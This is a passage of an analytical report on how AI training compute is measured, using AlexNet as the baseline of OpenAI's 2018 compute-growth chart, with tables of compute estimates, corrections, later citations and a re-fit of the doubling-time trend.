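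The source code doesn't settle what else the entry used. The Computer History Museum released the 2012 version in 2025, after five years of negotiations with Google, which owned the rights. In his announcement, Hsu, who led the effort for the museum, writes that there were many versions over the years and that a team at Google helped identify the right one. He doesn't mention any training logs.

The winning entry, including failed attempts, took less than 3.1 × 10^19 FLOP (0.36 pfs-days) in total, unless other machines did much of the computing. That is how much the two cards could have done by running nonstop for a year at the speed of the standard run, enough for 66 such runs (own calculation).

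### Why the standard figure leaves this out

In a footnote to the chart in *AI and compute* (2018), OpenAI wrote, "we ignore ensemble models." Researchers can increase the compute used by an ensemble, such as the winning entry's seven averaged networks, as much as they like by adding more networks, but each addition helps less. Sevilla and colleagues also give a single training-compute figure for each of their 123 systems. Neither dataset has an entry for the research that preceded these systems.

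Counting only the single run is practical for AlexNet because readers can estimate that run's compute from the 2012 paper to within about 15%. The estimate for the seven-network entry is uncertain by a factor of four, and for the year of tuning there is only an upper bound. Most later papers give even less information about failed runs, so a dataset that tried to include them would consist largely of guesses.

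The narrow figure is also useful for estimating how much computation someone needs to repeat the result once the design is known. Yadan and colleagues at Facebook, for example, could start from a working design that Krizhevsky had needed a year to find. The wider figure is better for estimating the resources that went into the discovery, or those a group needs to make a similar one.

OpenAI's method counts the computation spent on a search for better network designs if a program runs the search, but not if a person does. Its list includes Neural Architecture Search, a Google project in which one neural network proposed designs for others and learned from how well they worked. OpenAI counts all 12,800 trial networks, for a total of 1.9 million PF, though each took about 150 PF, a third of AlexNet's figure (own calculation). Counting them all makes sense because their results were the training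 data for the network that proposed the designs. But Krizhevsky did much the same job by hand when he changed the network, retrained it and kept what helped, and OpenAI counts only one of his runs.

### Final runs and research compute in recent models

At modern AI companies, the research around a final training run costs several times as much as the run itself. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the two costs for OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai had disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026, while the figures for OpenAI come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

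| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | R&D spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

*(The last column is an own calculation.)*

The companies spend the rest of the money on experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models they never release. Denain and Wu count both pre-training and later fine-tuning as part of a model's final run. By that standard, the training compute of two of the seven Toronto networks would include their pre-training.

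The shares are rough estimates. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of MiniMax's and Z.ai's final runs by dividing each model's estimated FLOP by an assumed chip speed and utilisation, then multiplying the result by an assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's training total, and its cost could be between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two, but this is a lower bound because the research spending still includes work on Hailuo.

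They also measured spending rather than FLOP. Chips tend to sit idle more during research, when jobs fail or researchers stop to debug, so a dollar of research probably buys fewer FLOP than a dollar of final training. The gap in FLOP is therefore probably smaller than the gap in spending.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to show whether it is correct.

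Leaving out research compute distorts a growth rate only if the ratio of research to final runs changes over time. If every project used ten times its final run, all the points on a logarithmic chart would move up by the same distance without changing the slope. AlexNet's ratio was probably between 8 and 66, where 8 is the lower illustration for the seven networks alone and 66 is the ceiling. OpenAI's 2024 ratio, measured by spending, was about 10. Moving from 66 to 10 over twelve years would make total research compute grow about 0.07 orders of magnitude a year more slowly than final runs, and moving from 8 to 10 would make it grow about 0.01 faster (own calculation). Either change is small compared with the 0.6 orders of magnitude a year that Sevilla and colleagues found for 2012 to 2022. Over the five years of OpenAI's original analysis, a fall from 66 to 10 would lower the growth rate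 by 0.16 orders of magnitude a year.

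## How did OpenAI's 2018 analysis use AlexNet as its starting point?

On 16 May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published a chart of 15 AI systems titled "AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero: 300,000x increase in compute". AlphaGo Zero is a Go program that Google DeepMind described in October 2017. It learned by self-play, generating its training data from games against itself.

OpenAI made two claims about the growth of training compute. The first, that it doubled every 3.4 months, comes from the slope of a line fitted to all 15 systems. The second, that it increased 300,000-fold, compares only AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, so any error in AlexNet's figure throws off the result by the same factor. In the fit, AlexNet is one of 15 points, and the line need not pass through it.

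### The 15 systems

OpenAI chose results that were "relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time", and came with enough detail for an estimate. The team counted operations for most of the systems and relied on hardware time for the rest. In most cases it also confirmed the estimate with the researchers who had built the system. The appendix gives values for 11 of the 15:

| System | PF | pfs-days | Multiple of AlexNet | Method |
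|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (Atari games) | 2.3 | 0.000027 | 0.005 | Counting |
| Dropout (training technique) | 184 | 0.0021 | 0.4 | Hardware time |
| AlexNet | 470 | 0.0054 | 1 | Counting |
| Visualizing and Understanding Conv Nets (image recognition) | 532 | 0.0062 | 1.1 | Hardware time |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 7,300 | 0.085 | 16 | Counting |
| VGG (image recognition) | 8,524 | 0.098 | 18 | Counting |
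| ResNets (image recognition) | 10,000 | 0.117 | 21 | Counting |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech recognition) | 26,000 | 0.30 | 55 | Counting |
| Xception (image recognition) | 450,000 | 5.0 | 960 | Hardware time |
| Neural Architecture Search (automated network design) | 1,900,000 | 22 | 4,000 | Counting |
| Neural Machine Translation | 6,900,000 | 79 | 15,000 | Hardware time |

*(Multiples are own calculations.)*

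The other four are GoogleNet (an image classifier), a bot for one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2, AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that also learned chess. OpenAI published no calculation for any of them, so readers can check the AlexNet figure that starts the 300,000-fold increase but not the AlphaGo Zero figure that ends it. The ratio implies that AlphaGo Zero took about 1,600 pfs-days, or 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP (own calculation).

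The largest value in the table, for Neural Machine Translation, is also one of the least certain. OpenAI started from a nine-day run on 96 GPUs. The production model used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but passed through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI took the geometric mean of 10 and 100, which is about 32. Using 10 or 100 instead would give roughly 24 or 240 pfs-days (own calculation).

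The Seq2Seq entry contains an arithmetic error, as its listed factors multiply to about 11,100 PF instead of 7,300 (own calculation). The difference is within OpenAI's error margin of a factor of 2 to 3, and it hardly matters on a chart that spans nearly eight orders of magnitude.

OpenAI did not apply its selection rule strictly. Its chart includes DQN, a 2013 DeepMind program that used little compute even for its time, about 1/200 as much as AlexNet. The journalist Dave Gershgorn thought the most interesting thing on the chart was "how much of an outlier DQN remains", according to Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months*, which collected reactions the day after the post came out.

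Meanwhile, OpenAI left six other well-known results out of the fit because they had used only modest amounts of compute. It listed them separately, with rougher estimates:

| Result | Date | pfs-days |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Is All You Need (the Transformer) | June 2017 | 0.089 |
| Adam (a method for updating weights) | December 2014 | Less than 0.0007 |
| Learning to Align and Translate | September 2014 | 0.018 |
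| GANs (image generation) | June 2014 | Less than 0.006 |
| Variational autoencoders (image generation) | December 2013 | Less than 0.0000055 |
| Word2Vec (numerical representations of words) | October 2013 | Less than 0.00045 |

OpenAI presented its list of low-compute results as evidence that "massive compute is certainly not a requirement to produce important results". *Learning to Align and Translate* took about 670 times as much compute as DQN, yet only DQN is on the chart. AlphaGo Zero appeared four months after the Transformer and took about 18,000 times as much compute (own calculations). The omissions from the chart show that the trend is far from describing AI research in general.

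### The fitted line and the 300,000-fold increase

The two claims about growth agree closely. AlexNet won its contest in September 2012, and DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero 61 months later. A 300,000-fold increase is log₂(300,000) ≈ 18.2 doublings, so compute doubled every

61 ÷ 18.2 ≈ 3.35 months.

Conversely, a line with a doubling time of 3.4 months rises by a factor of about 250,000 in 61 months (own calculations).

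The ratio and the slope did not have to agree, because the ratio depends only on AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, while the slope also depends on the 13 systems in between. The line can also have the same slope as one joining AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero but run well above or below both.

The ratio is much less certain than the doubling time derived from it. If OpenAI's estimates for the two systems were each wrong by a factor of 3, in opposite directions, the increase could be as small as 33,000-fold or as large as 2.7 million-fold, but the doubling time would only range from 4.1 to 2.9 months (own calculation). OpenAI gave no confidence interval for the fitted slope, so readers cannot tell from the post how much the 3.4-month figure would change if different systems were chosen.

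### Corrections to the post

The first version of the post had slightly different numbers. In its opening sentences, which AI Impacts copied, OpenAI wrote that compute had a doubling time of 3.5 months, compared with 18 months for Moore's law, and that it would have grown only 12-fold at the pace of Moore's law. The corrected version gives doubling times of 3.4 months for compute and two years for Moore's law, which lowers the 12-fold figure to 7-fold.

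The caption under the original chart already gave a doubling time of 3.43 months, so OpenAI probably didn't refit the line. Someone seems to have rounded that figure to 3.5 in the text. Over 61 months, compute that doubles every 3.5 months grows 180,000-fold, compared with 250,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months (own calculation).

The change to the Moore's law benchmark had a larger effect on OpenAI's comparison. Sevilla and colleagues describe Moore's law as a doubling of the density of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. Lowering the benchmark from 12-fold to 7-fold growth meant that AI compute had grown 43,000 times as much as the benchmark, rather than 25,000 times, although the AI data had not changed. Both benchmarks are a little high for the period between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Over exactly 61 months, an 18-month doubling gives a factor of 10 and a two-year doubling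 gives a factor of 6 (own calculations).

### Why the chart starts in 2012

OpenAI said it started in 2012 because few researchers used GPUs for machine learning before then, which would have made any of the results on the chart hard to achieve. AlexNet was the famous early example of what GPUs made possible, but the dropout paper, also on the chart, is slightly older.

OpenAI divided the history into four periods:

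| Period | Typical hardware | Training compute (pfs-days) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | GPUs uncommon | – |
| 2012 to 2014 | 1–8 GPUs, rated at 1–2 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 0.001–0.1 |
| 2014 to 2016 | 10–100 GPUs, rated at 5–10 × 10^12 FLOP/s | 0.1–10 |
| 2016 to 2017 | Specialised chips and faster connections between them | No range given |

In the third period, researchers mostly used additional chips by splitting each batch of examples among them, with diminishing returns like those Facebook's team had found with its Titans. OpenAI credited the growth after 2016 partly to methods that spread work over more chips. These included much larger batches; architecture search, whose trial networks can train separately; and expert iteration, in which a program searches for good moves and then trains on the results.

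According to OpenAI, better hardware explained only part of the trend. The main cause was that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. The appendix supports this. AlexNet trained for 5.5 days on two cards, while Neural Architecture Search ran for 28 days on 800 cards with 2.7 times the peak speed. The increase in hardware time breaks down as

400 (more chips) × 2.7 (faster chips) × 5.1 (more days) ≈ 5,400.

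On a logarithmic scale, the larger number of chips accounts for 70% of the growth and their higher speed for 11% (own calculations). Synced nevertheless reported that OpenAI had attributed the increase largely to hardware development.

### What OpenAI expected to happen next

OpenAI wrote that past trends "are not sufficient to predict how long the trend will continue", but that it would be a mistake to be confident that growth would stop in the short term. Cost would eventually limit the number of chips, and physics would limit their efficiency. But startups were developing chips specifically for AI, and companies already owned many chips for running finished models, some of which they could use for training. OpenAI therefore thought the trend could last for several more years.

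OpenAI's analysis also argued that training compute had plenty of room to grow. The largest training runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so "absolute limits remain far away". The limits were less distant in time than in money, though. Going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes 17.6 doublings, or five years at constant chip prices and a doubling time of 3.4 months (own calculation). Cheaper chips would add some time, but several more years of the trend would still have required a substantial part of the world's hardware spending.

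*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) raised the problem of affordability within two months. Others questioned what the trend meant for AI capabilities. OpenAI had written that more compute seemed to lead "predictably to better performance" in many areas, and that people should prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, used the trend to argue that "near-term AGI", meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, was plausible. Garfinkel replied in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that the same data could easily support the opposite conclusion. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard told Synced that "techies love playing with bigger toys" and that the chart showed only that researchers had access to more resources.

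### The 2019 addendum

In November 2019, Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI extended the chart back to the perceptron, a simple neural network that they dated to 1959. Sevilla and colleagues count ten added papers, though the extended chart has 11 new labels. The additions include NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text, the backgammon program TD-Gammon, and LeNet-5, an early convolutional network. Across these older systems, compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. At that pace, the 300,000-fold increase after AlexNet would have taken 36 years instead of five (own calculation).

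The older estimates are much rougher. Sastry and colleagues aimed to get within a factor of 10, compared with a factor of 2 to 3 for the later systems. They wrote programs to recreate the models and count their operations where they could, but many of the papers left out details of the computers involved. They also excluded expert systems, which follow hand-written rules, because these have no training run to measure. This exclusion matters for their conclusion that the "AI winters" (periods when funding collapsed) had little effect on training compute, because expert systems attracted much of the investment in those decades.

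OpenAI's original chart began in 2012, but in the addendum it wrote that "we clearly see two distinct eras", with the faster growth starting in about that year. It published no statistical test comparing 2012 with other possible starting dates, such as 2010 or 2014. It warned that it was difficult to draw strong conclusions from the data alone, and suggested that the earlier pace reflected both the limits of available computers and how much researchers were willing to spend.

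OpenAI described the second era as running "from 2012 to now", but the newest system in the extended chart is AlphaZero, from December 2017. Hao (2019) made the claim sound even more current in the MIT Technology Review article *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times faster…*, which compared the old doubling time with "the doubling time today". The factor of seven in the title is 24 months divided by 3.4 months.

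### How others used the figure

Three influential publications show how the figure changed as people repeated it. In *Green AI*, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) reproduced the chart to argue that AI research was becoming too expensive and too polluting, and that researchers should report how much computation their results take. The first sentence of their abstract says "the computations required for deep learning research" had grown about 300,000-fold from 2012 to 2018.

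This wording broadens OpenAI's claim, because the chart covers selected compute-heavy training runs, not the field's total use of computation. In Schwartz and colleagues' formula, the cost of a result is proportional to the cost of processing one example, the size of the dataset and the number of experiments, and OpenAI's figures generally leave out the last factor. Schwartz and colleagues also treated the chart as a record of training cost, which rises more slowly than compute when chips get cheaper.

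The paper also changed the dates and one of the systems. Its caption gives a 300,000-fold increase in compute "in 6 years", which would mean a doubling every 4.0 months (own calculation). Its text describes the chart as running from AlexNet to AlphaZero. Synced had also attributed the 300,000-fold increase to AlphaZero, but OpenAI's title names AlphaGo Zero. These differences don't weaken the case for reporting computation, which depends only on rapid growth in the compute needed for leading results. But the paper omits OpenAI's selection rule and margin of error.

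Stanford HAI's annual survey of AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, is closer to the original. It gives the doubling time, the 300,000-fold increase and the corrected 7-fold comparison. It explains that the chart covers "selected results", describes both estimation methods, and mentions the assumed utilisation of 33%. It leaves out the margin of error and the warnings about extrapolation. It also credits OpenAI with identifying a "structural break" in 2012, which in statistics means a testable change in a trend.

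Wladawsky-Berger (2020), summarising the Stanford report on a blog, then confused compute with performance, writing that "AI performance has been doubling every 3.4 months". OpenAI had measured the compute used in training, and its data do not show that systems became 300,000 times better at anything.

Lohn and Musser (2022) extended OpenAI's trend to show that it could not last. Their report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *AI and Compute*, has the same main title as OpenAI's post. With a 3.4-month doubling time and Google's cloud computing prices, a single training run would cost more than annual US GDP by June 2026. If the price of computing halved every two years, that date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, and might already have done so.

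Lohn and Musser's summary kept OpenAI's main qualification, that the trend covers only the most compute-intensive models, which aren't always the most important ones, but left out its margin of error. They also wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3", the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. This conflicts with their own figures, which put GPT-3's training compute at 600,000 times AlexNet's. That is 19.2 doublings in 92 months, or one every 4.8 months (own calculation). GPT-3 was only one doubling above AlphaGo Zero, which dates from 2017.

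A year earlier, Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, had found less than one doubling of training compute between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* also finds that growth slowed to 4.2 times a year after about 2018. Lohn and Musser themselves note later in their report that GPT-3 fell below the line.

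Lohn and Musser's projection also shows that the fitted trend doesn't run through AlexNet. They put the trend line at 20,000 pfs-days on the day GPT-3 came out, 5.5 times the 3,640 that GPT-3 took. A line that starts at AlexNet's 0.0054 pfs-days and doubles every 3.4 months reaches about 750,000 pfs-days by then, nearly 40 times their figure. Running their line backwards gives about 0.00014 pfs-days for September 2012, far below what AlexNet used (own calculations). Projecting the trend forward from AlexNet therefore matches the published growth rate but gives much higher totals.

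## Was AlexNet's training run large for 2012?

Training AlexNet took about nine times as much compute as the largest run from 2010 or 2011 in Epoch AI's current table of notable models, but it was not the largest run of 2012. OpenAI introduced its trend as one in "the largest AI training runs", which Carey mistakenly took to mean that AlexNet was the "largest experiment" of its year.

### Runs from 2010 to early 2013

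These are the main runs that Epoch AI lists around AlexNet's date. IDSIA is a Swiss AI research institute.

| Run | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent language model (Johns Hopkins) | September 2010 | 5.4 × 10^16 | 0.11 |
| Deep autoencoders (Toronto) | April 2011 | 3.7 × 10^16 | 0.08 |
| Committee of networks for handwritten digits (IDSIA) | September 2011 | 5.2 × 10^16 | 0.11 |
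| Dropout network on ImageNet (Toronto) | June 2012 | 2.7 × 10^17 | 0.57 |
| Unsupervised feature learner (Google) | July 2012 | 6.0 × 10^17 | 1.3 |
| AlexNet (Toronto) | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 1 |
| Speech network (Google) | December 2012 | 3.1 × 10^17 | 0.66 |
| Network for electron microscope images (IDSIA) | December 2012 | 4.8 × 10^17 | 1.02 |
| Language model (Google) | January 2013 | 2.6 × 10^18 | 5.5 |

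*(Multiples are own calculations.)*

Epoch AI lists ten training runs from 2010 and 2011, and half of them used less than 1/300 of AlexNet's compute. AlexNet ranks third by compute among the eight runs it lists from 2012. The order of the top three is uncertain because their estimates differ by less than 30%, and even estimates that Epoch AI labels "Confident" could be off by a factor of 3.

The Toronto group had come close to AlexNet's training compute a few months earlier, in its dropout paper. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) describes a network trained on the 2010 contest's images. Its first guess was wrong for 42.4% of the test images, compared with 45.7% for the best earlier system. The network trained for four days on a single GTX 580, which would have done 5.5 × 10^17 FLOP at peak speed. Epoch AI's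 figure therefore corresponds to 50% utilisation, while OpenAI's lower figure of 184 PF is based on one-third utilisation (own calculation).

AlexNet's rank also depends on counting only one of the seven networks in the winning entry. Training the five ordinary networks took 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP in total, nearly four times Epoch AI's figure for Google's feature learner.

### Google's feature learner

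In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to detect faces without labels showing which images contained them. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and used these to train an autoencoder, a network trained to turn an image into a set of features and rebuild the image from them. The autoencoder had a billion parameters, about 17 times as many as AlexNet.

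Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. Each copy of the network was so large that the team split it across 169 machines. Five copies trained on different portions of the images and exchanged updates through central servers.

Afterwards, the team tested individual neurons as face detectors on 37,000 images. The best neuron was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time and 74% for the best of 100,000 simple filters. Other neurons responded to human bodies and to cats, which is why people remember this as the network that found cats on YouTube.

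The team also trained the network to sort ImageNet photographs into 22,000 categories. It reached 15.8% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier system. Without pre-training on unlabelled images, the paper's main subject, it still reached 13.6%, so about two thirds of the improvement didn't depend on that method (own calculation).

Epoch AI's compute figure for this run is much less certain than its figure for AlexNet. Google's network didn't reuse weights at different positions in the image, so the shortcut of six operations per parameter works here:

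6 × 10^9 parameters' worth of operations × 10^7 images = 6 × 10^16 FLOP per pass

Epoch AI's total equals ten passes through the images, but Le and colleagues report only the training time, not the number of passes. Estimating from hardware gives a far higher total. If each core had a peak speed of 10^10 FLOP/s, a modest assumption for a server processor of the time, and achieved the 17% utilisation that OpenAI usually assumes for such processors, the run took

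16,000 × 10^10 × 3 × 86,400 × 0.17 ≈ 7 × 10^18 FLOP,

or 15 times as much as AlexNet. This is probably too high, because the team set aside some of the cores for reading and sending data.

A later replication suggests a figure in between. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, trained networks of the same size and similar design in "a couple of days" on three machines with four GPUs each. Their main operations ran at about 0.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s per GPU. Twelve GPUs at that speed can do at most 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP in two days (own calculation). Coates and colleagues trained their networks one layer at a time, so this total is only a rough guide to the compute used in Google's run.

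Epoch AI dates the run to July 2012, but a first version of the paper came out in December 2011. If that version described the same run, AlexNet did not use more training compute than every run from 2010 and 2011.

### Why the Google run did not become the baseline

AlexNet's result was easier to compare with other work than the Google run's. The Toronto team beat its competitors by 10.9 percentage points on a shared test. Le and colleagues measured face detection on a test set they had put together themselves, and their ImageNet comparison used a different random split of the images from earlier work. Their main finding, that a network can learn about faces without labels, was interesting, but it wasn't a score that other researchers could try to beat.

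Google's hardware cost around $1 million, according to The Register (2013), while AlexNet needed two consumer graphics cards. Coates and colleagues thought that resources like Google's were "likely beyond those available to most deep learning researchers".

Within a year, cheaper hardware made Google's approach look wasteful. The Register put the cost of Coates and colleagues' GPU system at about $20,000. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the two systems to argue that an idea's success often depends on whether it suits the available hardware, as neural networks suit GPUs. The GPU system had three machines, each with two quad-core processors, so Hooker's figure of two processor cores and four GPUs roughly describes only one of them.

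OpenAI left Google's run off its 2018 chart without saying why. The run was well known and used a lot of compute for its time, so it met two of OpenAI's three criteria. It may have failed the third, which requires a paper to give enough information to estimate the compute used. Without the number of passes, one would have to guess how efficiently the 16,000 cores worked together.

### Did the deep learning era start in 2010 or 2012?

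Many accounts date the start of the deep learning era to AlexNet, while Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010. They agree that AlexNet was a large model, trained on GPUs, that outperformed traditional methods, but they argue in an appendix that earlier models had some or all of these features.

On model size, they point to systems at least as large as AlexNet from the early 2000s onwards. One of their examples, a face detector from 2001, wasn't a neural network. Another was a 2009 network with 100 million parameters, compared with AlexNet's 60 million. Le and colleagues, who put other large networks at around 10 million parameters, seem to have overlooked it. Networks about as deep as AlexNet existed by 2010. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to the training compute of a convolutional network like AlexNet.

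GPU training was not new either. Researchers had described its advantages for large models by 2005 and trained convolutional networks on GPUs by 2006.

Deep networks could win contests before 2012 with very little compute. IDSIA's networks greatly improved on the best results for handwritten digits in 2010 and 2011, and the recurrent language model of 2010 beat all its competitors on a test based on the *Wall Street Journal*. IDSIA also beat every traditional system in a contest to recognise traffic signs. Epoch AI estimates that training a 2011 IDSIA committee for traffic signs took 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP, about 1/475 of AlexNet's training compute.

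As a fourth piece of evidence, Sevilla and colleagues note that the leading speech recognition laboratories came to expect major advances from deep learning between 2009 and early 2012, before the ImageNet result.

All this is good evidence that the methods were working by 2010. The case for 2012 is that the ImageNet result changed how much researchers and companies were willing to spend. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* reports that four entrants used GPUs in the 2012 contest and 110 did in 2014, nearly the whole field. Because the memory of two cards had limited the size of the winning network, AlexNet also gave researchers a reason to pay for more chips, which OpenAI considered the main cause of the later growth in compute.

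One weakness of that case is that the number of entrants with GPUs shows how quickly a method spread, not how much compute anyone used. Another is that Google was willing to use 1,000 machines for a training run before the contest. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012), presented at the same conference as the AlexNet paper, describes DistBelief, the software Google had written for such runs.

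Training compute also did not jump right after the contest. In Epoch AI's table, Google's language model of January 2013 remained the largest run until June 2014, when a Microsoft image network took 3.4 × 10^18 FLOP. The record then rose almost a hundredfold by December. If AlexNet led people to use more compute, the effect took more than a year to appear, which is plausible because they had to buy machines and write software for them.

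Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute went from doubling about every 20 months to doubling about every six, with no visible jump at the transition. Their growth rates barely change if the era starts in 2012 instead of 2010. But their dataset has only seven models from 2010 and 2011, and the ten from those years in Epoch AI's current table differ in training compute by up to a factor of 150. These data are too sparse and scattered to settle whether the era began in 2010 or 2012.

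### How much larger could a run have been?

The GTX 580 could have supported far larger runs than AlexNet. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) estimates how large a run these cards could have supported if cost were no concern. The simulator calculates how much time GPUs lose to exchanging data as a run uses more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu entered the card's speed and memory and the speed of the connections, then looked for the largest three-month run that kept utilisation above 80% of its peak.

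The answer was about 10^26 FLOP, on 16 million cards. That is about 200 million times AlexNet's compute and almost five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. At around $300 each, the cards alone would have cost about $5 billion.

The simulated run divides the work in three ways. It trains 1,024 copies of the network on different examples, splits each copy's layers into 32 groups, and spreads the work within each layer over 512 cards:

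1,024 × 32 × 512 ≈ 16.8 million cards

At peak speed, that many cards would perform 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so the result requires about 50% utilisation (own calculation).

Nobody could have carried out this run in 2012. Erdil and Besiroglu simulated a modern large language model, a design no one had yet invented, and assumed ideal conditions. They also guessed some of the inputs, including network delays. Their estimate is best read as an upper limit set by the chips alone.

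The practical limit was much lower, mainly because of communication between machines. Coates and colleagues calculated that sending a large network's parameters to another machine over ordinary Ethernet would take at least eight seconds, while a GPU could process a training image in milliseconds. They solved this with faster connections and built a cluster of 64 GTX 680s, a card NVIDIA released in 2012. At the speeds they measured, the cluster could do up to 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP in three days, or 28 times AlexNet's total (own calculation). So even a university group could use far more compute than AlexNet with hardware from the same year, once it had the right connections and software.

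### Catching up with existing hardware

Because AlexNet used so little of what was available, growth measured from it has two components:

training compute = (largest run the hardware allows) × (share of that limit used)

AlexNet used about 5 × 10^-9 of the simulated limit on training compute, so compute could grow by a factor of about 200 million without any progress in hardware. Developers could use more of what the limit allowed by buying more chips, running them for longer and writing software to connect them, while better chips would raise the limit itself.

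Most of the growth in OpenAI's data came from something other than the usual pace of chip improvement. Moore's law accounts for only a factor of about 6 in the 300,000-fold increase. The remaining factor of 50,000 makes up 86% of the growth on a logarithmic scale (own calculation), though some of it came from another kind of hardware progress, chips designed specifically for neural networks.

Training AlphaGo Zero on AlexNet's hardware would have taken about 22,000 GTX 580s running for three months, or roughly $7 million worth of cards (own calculation, using the 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP implied by OpenAI's ratio and the efficiency of the simulated run). This is within the range that OpenAI gave for the cost of the hardware behind the largest runs of 2018. In principle, the computing power for the whole increase was therefore already on sale in 2012 at a similar price, although nobody knew how to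 use it that way.

Catching up can increase training compute much faster than hardware progress does, but it gets expensive. AlexNet's two graphics cards cost $600 at $300 each. Spending 10,000 times as much would come to $6 million, which a large company can easily afford for an experiment. Another 10,000-fold increase would bring the cost to $60 billion.

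## Does starting at AlexNet bias the measured growth rate?

AlexNet could distort the measured growth of training compute if its compute estimate is wrong, if it tilts the fitted line as an early point in a small sample, or if 2012 is an unrepresentative year to start. In OpenAI's data, even a threefold error in AlexNet's estimate would change the doubling time by only about ten days. Including AlexNet makes growth look slower, because it used more compute than the trend line gives for 2012. The start year affects the measured rate a lot in a small sample of compute-heavy systems, but hardly at all in a broad sample.

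### An error in AlexNet's figure

The 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero amounts to 18.2 doublings in 61 months. If AlexNet really took *k* times the standard figure, and AlphaGo Zero's figure is right, log₂ *k* of those doublings disappear:

doubling time = 61 ÷ (18.2 − log₂ *k*) months

| AlexNet's compute | Increase to AlphaGo Zero | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the standard figure | 900,000-fold | 3.1 |
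| Standard figure | 300,000-fold | 3.35 |
| Three times the standard figure | 100,000-fold | 3.7 |
| Five networks | 60,000-fold | 3.8 |
| Seven networks, 90 epochs of pre-training (30 times) | 10,000-fold | 4.6 |
| Upper bound for a year of work (66 times) | 4,500-fold | 5.0 |

*(Own calculations.)*

OpenAI set a factor of 3 as the outer margin of error for its compute estimates across all the systems it analyzed. The estimate for AlexNet is uncertain by only about 15%, and an error of that size would change the doubling time by roughly a day.

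The last three rows overstate the effect because they use wider definitions of AlexNet's compute, while AlphaGo Zero's figure still leaves out its developers' failed attempts.

An error in AlexNet's compute estimate cannot explain why others found much slower growth. To match the 5.7-month doubling time that Sevilla and colleagues found for 2012 to 2022, AlexNet's training compute would have to be about 180 times the standard figure, which is nearly three times the upper bound in the table (own calculation).

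### AlexNet's pull on the fitted line

OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time comes from a line fitted to 15 systems. Its appendix gives compute values for 11 of them, and AlphaGo Zero's can be calculated from the 300,000-fold ratio between it and AlexNet. These 12 points are enough to repeat most of the fit. The re-fit below is this report's own calculation and uses operation counts where OpenAI gives them and hardware estimates elsewhere. The publication dates come from Epoch AI, except for DeepSpeech2, which isn't in Epoch's table and came out in December 2015.

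| System | Date | Compute (PF) | Fitted line (PF) | Compute ÷ line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | June 2012 | 184 | 16 | 11 |
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 470 | 37 | 13 |
| Visualizing and Understanding Conv Nets | November 2013 | 532 | 630 | 0.85 |
| DQN | December 2013 | 2.3 | 810 | 0.003 |
| VGG | September 2014 | 8,524 | 4,900 | 1.8 |
| Seq2Seq | September 2014 | 7,300 | 5,100 | 1.4 |
| DeepSpeech2 | December 2015 | 26,000 | 118,000 | 0.22 |
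| ResNets | December 2015 | 10,000 | 119,000 | 0.08 |
| Neural Machine Translation | September 2016 | 6,900,000 | 890,000 | 7.7 |
| Xception | October 2016 | 450,000 | 970,000 | 0.47 |
| Neural Architecture Search | November 2016 | 1,900,000 | 1,200,000 | 1.6 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 141,000,000 | 13,000,000 | 11 |

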